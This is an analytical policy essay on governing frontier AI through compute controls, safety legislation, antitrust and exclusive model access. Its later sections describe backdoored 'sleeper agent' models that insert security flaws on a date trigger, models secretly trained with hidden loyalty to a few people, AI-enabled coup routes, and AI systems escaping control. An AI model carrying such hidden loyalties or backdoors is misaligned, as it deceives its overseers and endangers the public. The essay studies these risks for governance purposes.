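Suppose a developer wants to perform $10^{26}$ operations, a figure that several rules use, in 90 days. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that goes into useful training. The developer would need about 32,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts and be hard to hide from the electricity company. Outsiders can still misjudge what the chips were doing. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high.

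The supply chain is very concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips of this kind, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the machines TSMC needed. The researchers call this concentration a key factor behind the other three properties. A government that wants to control compute therefore has to win over only a few firms. Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities were exploring ways to make these markets more competitive. If they succeeded, governments would lose much of that control.

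### Four measures, from least to most power

| Measure | Who learns what | Who can stop what | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs | A regulator learns that a model exists and how much compute it took | The report itself stops nothing | In force in the EU above $10^{25}$ operations. The US federal duty ended in January 2025 |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | The provider learns who rents its chips | The provider can turn a customer away | A US licence rule has covered overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms since 19 November |
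| Location checks on chips | The chip maker learns roughly where each chip is | The chip maker can refuse to sell more chips | Congressional leaders have agreed on a bill, which is not yet law. Nvidia requires checks on its own terms |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Whoever renews the licence learns which chips are running | The same party can stop or slow any of those chips | Researchers have proposed it |

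An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. The threshold was $10^{23}$ for models trained on biological sequences, which can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the EU, developers have had to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations since August 2025. The main danger of reporting is a leak. Sastry and colleagues point out that rivals who learn how much compute went into a model can work out how much they would have to spend to match it. Reporting confers the least power, since developers don't need permission to train.

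With identity checks, a cloud provider verifies its customers, as a bank does before opening an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. Under a newer Commerce rule, an overseas data centre needs an American licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 points under US export rules, so the limit is about 760 of them. That many chips would need some ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier training. A data centre can comply only if it knows who its customers are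 and where they are headquartered.

Sastry and colleagues would not let providers decide who gets access, since providers make money by admitting too many customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may also be tempted to admit too few, because they develop their own models and compete with the AI developers who rent their chips, though a customer turned away by one provider can try another. Detailed checks on customers could also show these companies how large a model a competitor was training.

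### Nvidia as inspector

Location checks give more power to whoever runs them than identity checks do, because a single company can carry them out for most of the market. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

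The delay in a chip's answer limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers a message within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres from the server that sent it. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or a computer at the approved site could answer for a chip that had left. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, put the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. The checks can detect that a chip has gone from Malaysia to China, but not that it has moved across a city. They don't show who is using the chip, which is why governments also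 want identity checks.

凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that the software is not a remote shutdown system. Nvidia can instead withhold the next shipment, and a neocloud that refuses to be monitored has few other places to buy. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that neoclouds must also give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. The lists could reveal a Chinese company using a front company. Taking chips back from late builders mainly helps Nvidia send scarce chips where customers can use them soonest, and has little to do with smuggling. Nvidia has invested in several neoclouds, including CoreWeave, so it may learn the plans of their competitors. It has not published the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applies them evenly.

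Congress may soon make location checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sold abroad by American companies are tracked or regularly counted. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that this bill and two others needed to join the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Spying allegations connected with Nvidia had improved the bills' chances, as Reuters predicted in November (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

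The industry's objection to tracking is now much weaker. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but it announced its own tracking requirement less than three weeks after the article was published.

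The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose how to verify chips' locations, such as through signals from the chip or periodic audits. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners can move smuggled chips out before a scheduled audit. Audits are less intrusive than constant tracking, but they can replace it only if inspectors can arrive unannounced.

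### Chips that stop working

A chip could also carry a licence that expires. Sastry and colleagues describe a small processor on the chip that holds a digital certificate. A regulator renews the certificate periodically, and the chip's producer administers the system. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. The regulator could therefore disable or slow a smuggled chip by not renewing its certificate, without knowing where the chip was.

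If a chip's licence lasts 90 days, a smuggler may get 90 days of use from a stolen chip. If it lasts one day, a two-day failure of the licensing system would stop every chip the system covers, including those that hospitals and banks rely on.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He compared it to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, in which a researcher soon found a flaw. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors. But Sastry and colleagues, who did not sell chips, raised the same danger. They added that an AI system acting against its developers' intentions might use the mechanism to disable computers.

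They also mention in a footnote that a producer could use such chips to enforce its own terms of service. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, Windsurf lost a service it rented. A chip producer with this power could stop machines that a customer had already bought, in a dispute that had nothing to do with safety. If the producer also supplied most of the market, the customer would struggle to replace the machines.

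A fixed limit on how chips connect would give less power to whoever imposes it. Sastry and colleagues suggest chips that exchange data at full speed only within a group approved in advance, which would make it impractical to join them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The chips would work indefinitely without renewed approval. The limit could hinder harmless work that needs many connected chips, and Sastry and colleagues leave open where to set it.

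### Where to set the threshold

Each of these measures needs a threshold that separates large computing projects from ordinary ones. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies above $10^{26}$ operations. In December, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that the figure includes the later stages of training and called Kaplan's statement "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers most of the models, not all, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded the threshold.

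If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, and reporting and safety tests cost a developer $3 million per model, the burden looks like this:

| Threshold (operations) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Cost of renting them | Cost of compliance as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ | 32,000 | $139 million | 2% |
| $10^{25}$ | 3,200 | $14 million | 22% |
| $10^{24}$ | 320 | $1.4 million | 216% |

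Lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ would cover many more of the capable models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that figure by mid-2025. But a duty with a negligible cost for a large company would take a fifth of a smaller developer's compute budget, and some small developers would give up or build on a large company's model. This would raise rivals' costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described, even if nobody intended it.

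Keeping the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations can also concentrate power by burdening companies that are already behind. Suppose one company has discovered an efficient training method and needs $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for a model, while a competitor using older methods needs three times as many for an equally capable one. The rule then applies only to the competitor, although the two models are equally dangerous.

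A lower threshold also goes out of date. If developers need $g$ times less compute each year to reach a given ability, then lowering the threshold by a factor of $k$ delays the moment when a model of that ability falls below it by

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. With a tenfold cut in the threshold and a threefold annual gain in efficiency, the delay is about two years and one month. With a sixfold gain it is about fifteen months. The pace may be increasing. The evaluation group METR examined how well OpenAI's models predict text from the company's own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, reported that the measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. That alone doesn't show whether better methods or more chips caused the change, though a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz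 (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks gains in efficiency are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

Legislators have tried to soften the threshold's effects. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies, including any with a dangerous model. The EU lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below $10^{25}$ because of its abilities, which catches efficient developers but leaves more to the regulator's judgment. A low threshold does the least harm to competition when developers above it only have to fill in a form, and much more when they need permission to use their chips.

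### Checking the work without seeing it

A regulator that monitors what a chip is computing could learn a company's secrets. Several techniques are meant to prevent this, but some are much closer to ready than others.

Attestation is already in commercial use. The chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and someone can check the signature remotely. Nvidia's data-centre chips offer this so that customers can check that a cloud provider is not reading their data. A regulator faces a harder problem, because the chip's owner may be trying to cheat and can take the machine apart.

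The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed another method in 2023. While a model trains, the chips occasionally record a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes whenever the weights change but reveals nothing about them. The developer keeps the training records, and an inspector later re-runs a few randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the fingerprints match. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 at random would detect this about 95% of the time. Both sides have to trust the machine that performs the check, since it handles the real weights.

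A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for that trust. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million weights. The largest open models have about 100,000 times as many weights and take many steps to train, so such proofs were then far from practical for a frontier model.

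In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) rely on auditors instead of cryptography. Each AI company would log every computing job but publish only the share of its compute that went to each purpose, such as serving customers or developing stronger models. They think a determined company could defeat a basic audit, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could hide 60,000 of them, nearly twice as many as our example developer needed for its 90-day run. These audits could show how a company divides its compute, but they couldn't rule out one secret model.

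### Five guardrails and the licensed chip

Sastry and colleagues concede that controlling compute has serious costs. Monitoring may reveal private activity and trade secrets. Restrictions could slow a digital economy that has grown largely because people can use computers without asking permission. Central control could also help companies to capture the regulator, and governments to suppress dissent. The researchers warn that it could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes." They recommend five guardrails, which a chip with an expiring licence would find hard to satisfy:

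1. Exclude small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI. A university with eight chips and a company with 80,000 may own the same type, so a licence built into the chip would cover both. The regulator could give small owners permanent licences, but then it would need a register of who owns how many.
2. Research and adopt methods that preserve privacy. A licence can meet this condition if it depends only on who owns the chip and where it is. If it depends on what the chip computes, it needs verification methods that are not yet ready.
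3. Use these controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. An expired licence would stop cancer research as surely as weapons research. Sastry and colleagues would consider remote shutdown only where the expected harm is extremely high, and location checks address smuggling with less power.
4. Review periodically which technologies the controls cover. A regulator can drop a type of chip from its list, but the mechanism stays in the hardware for years, and a later government could put it to another use.
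5. Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control. If licences lapse by default, a regulator can shut down a data centre by doing nothing, which leaves the owner without a decision to appeal against. Licences that renew automatically, unless an official gives reasons for refusing, would fix that on paper. But the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic gave no details, and with licensed chips the department would not have needed the company to carry it out.

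## Safety laws and agreements among AI companies

Legislators can place safety duties directly on the companies that train AI models, without waiting for licensed chips. Like a low compute threshold, these duties can favour the companies already ahead, because they cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If a safety plan and an audit cost $5 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a developer that earns $100 million a year and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

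A law that requires approval before release can also favour the leading developers. Officials have to learn what a safe model looks like, and many of the people who can teach them work for those developers or used to. A newcomer with an unusual method then has to convince reviewers who were trained on the leaders' methods. Delays also hurt newcomers more, since a company with ten products on sale can survive a three-month review more easily than a start-up with none. If the industry arranged this on purpose, it would be regulatory capture, but honest reviewers could produce the same result.

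### California's exemption

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine those developers up to $1 million for each violation.

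Because companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the heavier duties, those duties would take at most 1% of a covered company's revenue if they cost $5 million a year. SB 53 also gives nobody the power to approve or block a model. It puts duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, whereas an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, an objection that also applies to SB 53.

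Developers have not published what SB 53 costs them, and there seems to be no independent measurement. The $5 million is therefore only an illustration, and most confident claims that such laws crush start-ups or cost next to nothing also lack data. The compute threshold suggests that few small companies pay much, since renting the chips for a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs well over $100 million. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post about a federal draft with lighter duties for small developers, says that almost every developer is currently either large or not covered. It adds that a test based on revenue exempts rich companies that sell nothing yet, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Another LessWrong post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, values that company at $32 billion.

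SB 53 lets companies write their own safety plans, which may produce good documents but little else. In the model by Burnat and Davidson, a vendor does exactly what the visible requirement demands, then spends only as much on preventing harm as the risk of getting caught justifies. In their example with low switching costs, adding strong independent audits reduces the probability of harm from 0.27 to zero. These values are also illustrative, but they show why the federal bills of 2026 focus on who checks the companies.

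### Who could stop a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before them, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Anthropic had also circulated its own bill.

| Proposal | Who examines the developer or its models | Who can stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Private verifiers with a government licence | The Commerce Department | Stay in force, under the November revision |
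| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Private verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, which must approve each advanced model before release | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft by Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Gives way on frontier AI, in the leaked version |

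The July version of the FRONTIER Act sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed verifier, which can see their unredacted records at any time. A company with no revenue would still fall outside both tiers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design for using the industry's specialists while the department sets licensing criteria and steps in only when catastrophe is imminent.

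The developer would still choose and presumably pay its verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. To help protect verifiers' independence, the bill would have Congress's audit office report on it every year. Leading developers could also gain influence through the framework, which must incorporate widely accepted industry practices. They write many of those practices, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A verifier must then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves it considerable discretion.

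The power to stop a model comes with more limits. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce makes a fresh finding. Each order must include its reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must justify it at a hearing. The department's June order against Anthropic met none of those requirements. But the bill limits only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, and the June order was based on export controls, so a later administration might use them again.

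MONITOR would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without officials' approval, but this might not add much to the power officials already have. The Center for American Progress argues that the Trump administration already runs a licensing regime in effect, although the administration's executive order of 2 June said that nothing in it should create one. Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would in effect formalise current practice, and they report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A licensing law with published criteria and a right of appeal could give officials less discretion than they have now.

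Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government staff would replace private verifiers and test models before a company used them, even internally. Developers would therefore no longer pay their own examiners. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

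The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, and the form of that limit would affect competition. If one company's best model scores 100 on some measure, a rival's scores 50, and each may improve by 20% a year, the rival reaches 100 after almost four years, when the leader has reached 200. Such a limit would preserve the leader's twofold advantage while it was in force, whereas a fixed ceiling that was the same for every company would let the rival catch up.

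### Anthropic's bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that under the bill evaluators would need no licence and would follow no official standards. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

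Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. In a July statement published by Capitol Releases, he had called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Hashim says Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough," promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

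Anthropic's draft is poor evidence of a plan to exclude competitors, because it would have protected every frontier developer from the government. A company trying to shut out newcomers would be expected to ask for a strict licence that they couldn't get, but Anthropic asked for a weak one, and safety advocates attacked it for that. The draft makes more sense as a response to an official's order that had cut off Anthropic's best products for 18 days, after which the company wanted a judge to have a say in any similar order. That is a reasonable wish, but weakening a rule that would bind Anthropic could also serve its own interests.

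### A slowdown and a lawsuit

Companies can also restrain themselves by agreement, without a law. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei expected antitrust problems and asked the US government to mediate the talks or at least permit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. Constantin also notes that even with an American waiver, the companies would have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

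Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all such subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that a slowdown would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, but say that the law forbids the "shortcut" of doing it together. Their lawyer also warns that people could lose control of AI if private agreements among profit-making companies govern it.

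Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Publicly supporting the same idea does not prove that the companies made an agreement, and Altman could have decided by himself to match Anthropic. The companies may also lobby together for a law that slows everyone, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1961 that railways had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

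### Safety measure and restraint of trade

A joint slowdown can protect the public and restrain trade at the same time. Suppose four companies with 100 million paying subscribers in total delay their next models by six months, and the better models would have been worth an extra $5 a month to each subscriber. The delay costs subscribers $3 billion, while the companies save money on chips. If it also cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by one percentage point, it prevents an expected $10 billion in damage. If it cuts that chance by only a tenth of a point, it prevents an expected $1 billion, and the public is worse off. Nobody can yet measure that reduction in risk, so the same agreement could help or harm the public.

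AI companies might need an agreement because they are racing each other. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to those that carry on, so each may keep going even if all would prefer to stop. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may also discourage plainly beneficial cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance as early as 2024, the year the American agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

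American courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal without examining their effects, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements, including technical standards, by their effects. The challenger first has to show harm to competition, and the companies can then offer a justification that benefits competition. The challenger can answer that a less restrictive measure would have achieved the same benefit. A standard usually survives if it rests on technical merit, is open to everyone, and leaves each company to decide how much to sell and at what price. Calling a standard a safety measure does not protect companies that rig it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a rival's plastic conduit, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to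 exempt them from antitrust law.

Felstead's list of ways to cooperate includes items on both sides of this divide. Companies that test one another's models or share incident reports still compete on everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic tried testing each other's models in 2025. An agreement to pause whenever a model crosses a dangerous threshold looks partly like a standard, because it depends on a test, and partly like a limit on output. A shared release calendar looks like a cartel. Any pause also faces the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the engineers, which rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. The companies would do better to argue that customers get a safer product.

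Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Antitrust specialists were milder when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked them in November whether rivals who agree to slow the rollout of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). The Chamber chose these specialists, so their answers are not a survey of the profession.

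Guidance tells companies when the agencies will not take action against them, but it does not stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. A narrow antitrust exemption would. Congress passed one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks, and it did not cover price-fixing or dividing markets. An amendment on AI security risks by Schiff and Senator Jim Banks, printed in the Congressional Record, borrows definitions from that law. An exemption for sharing warnings would still not allow companies to agree to slow down together.

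### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a typical probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight.

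Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

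If Kaplan is right, the measure used to set the limit would affect competition as well as safety. Companies that are good at reinforcement learning could keep improving after reaching it, while those that rely on predicting text would have to stop. Each developer therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a measure that leaves it room to grow, whatever it believes about the danger. A uniform limit would at least let companies below it catch up. But if the leaders judged whether a newcomer's safeguards were good enough to pass, they would have the power over their competitors that North Carolina's dentists had over the teeth-whitening kiosks.

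## What exclusive control of advanced AI makes possible

A limit on releasing a model usually still allows its developer to use it. Staff can go on writing code, designing experiments and searching for software flaws with a system that nobody else has. A slight lead over competitors' products may gain the developer some market share, but a large lead may also give the people who control the system an advantage over courts, armies and elected governments.

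### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees reportedly no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some people inside and outside the companies wanted to stop training new models, while others wanted to keep the strongest ones for internal use and give outsiders only products built on them. The sources were anonymous and Mills gave no measurements, but some evidence of the models' abilities is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved for over 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

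Anthropic had acknowledged one such model, "Model 2", in August. It used the model "heavily" alongside Mythos 5 for coding and other work and had no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it trains many experimental versions that it never means to sell, so it had not necessarily judged Model 2 too dangerous. But it was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

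Outsiders can usually measure the gap between internal and public models only afterwards. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get* by the AI safety group Redwood Research. Redwood thought that competition had since shortened these gaps. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, 105 days later. Open models have trailed public closed ones by an average of four months this year, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Somebody who relied on open models could therefore have been seven or eight months behind Anthropic's staff.

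The date of the first internal use comes from *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog note that criticises delays of this kind. It argues that an AI system that does the research for its own successor can pass on harmful goals, or loyalty to a few people, before anyone tests the successor for release. Delaying the release protects the public from hackers for a while, but also leaves outsiders less able to understand what the company has. The note recommends delaying public release only when the developer also slows its development and internal use. It acknowledges that a public release lets competitors use the model to speed up their own research, which may be the biggest drawback.

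METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) also warns that even a model in storage is dangerous if someone can steal it. Most safety rules still focus on release. California's SB 53 does require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state summaries, but it gives the state no power to stop that use.

### How a small group could seize power

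Seizing a state has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who controlled the army, the police and the KGB tried to take over, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, and they describe three ways this could happen.

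A head of government could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that openly follow the leader's orders. Each replacement can look like an ordinary efficiency measure, and the leader may already have the legal authority to make it. Once AI systems do enough of these jobs, the leader can ignore a court ruling or an election result without anyone else's consent.

**Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company or a few engineers could secretly train a model to serve them. If it passed its safety tests, governments might install it in military equipment or use it to build other AI systems, which might inherit the loyalty. At a chosen moment, it would act for the people who trained it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security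 flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An inspector would also have to find the trigger, which the researchers already knew because they had planted it.

Exclusive access means that a few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that surpasses human experts in hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. The US military's main force of cyber operators has about 6,000 people. A company that could run 100,000 copies of a model with the same skills would have more than sixteen times as many operators, and a small group could direct them.

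Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems that are more capable and more widely used than those of 2026. Mills reported that the companies' internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, and armies are still mostly human. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, but those who have it would need to turn a lead in software into a lead in weapons, money or supporters before they could overturn a government. That would take time and give other people a chance to notice.

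### How the restrictions affect each route

API-only access, secret weights and controls on computing power can each block one route to power while opening another.

| Restriction | Open loyalty to one person | Hidden loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-only access | Harder for an outside leader, whom the developer can refuse | Easier to hide, because the developer can change the model at any time | Easier, because the developer decides who gets which model |
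| Secret weights | Harder, because the leader cannot remove the model's refusals | Easier to hide, because outsiders cannot examine the model directly | Easier until a competitor catches up |
| Compute control | Easier if the leader also controls the chips | Little direct effect | Harder if limits bind everyone, easier if they bind only rivals |

A developer that controls its models can restrain a government. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and it could refuse more effectively because it kept the weights. Publishing weights weakens a company's monopoly, but if the model is strong enough, a government could retrain it to obey any order, and the company could no longer refuse.

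Protection against hidden loyalties is weakest when a developer both keeps the weights secret and controls every update. Inspectors who approve one version of a model learn little about the version in use days later, unless the developer must prove that the two are the same. Publishing the weights would give inspectors a fixed version to examine, though *Sleeper Agents* suggests that they could still miss a trigger for hidden behavior.

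Compute controls can prevent secret training runs, which would help outsiders notice an attempt to get far ahead. But a licence that lets an official switch off other people's chips would also let that official disable competing AI systems during a political crisis. That power could stop a coup or help one succeed, depending on who held it.

### The case for strong central control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to accept some of these dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are beneficial or mixed, but one might be so destructive and so easy to use that it would almost certainly devastate any civilisation without very strong controls. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made one from household materials.

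If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 attackers, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss 80. Neither punishing attackers afterwards nor giving everyone else the weapon would help. Prevention might require extensive surveillance, and a single country that refused to cooperate could make everyone else's efforts useless. Bostrom acknowledged that such surveillance could entrench a tyranny, but he argued that some technologies might leave no safer choice, and that nobody can rule out in advance that we will discover one.

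Advanced AI could be such a technology if it let ordinary people design a pathogen that spread faster than medicine could respond. AI projects can also resemble draws from the urn. If each of four companies has an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Companies that use similar methods would tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but a race that makes them careless would raise it. A single project could take its time and guard one set of weights, with the help from security agencies that RAND thought necessary against the strongest attackers.

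### Should the West have one project?

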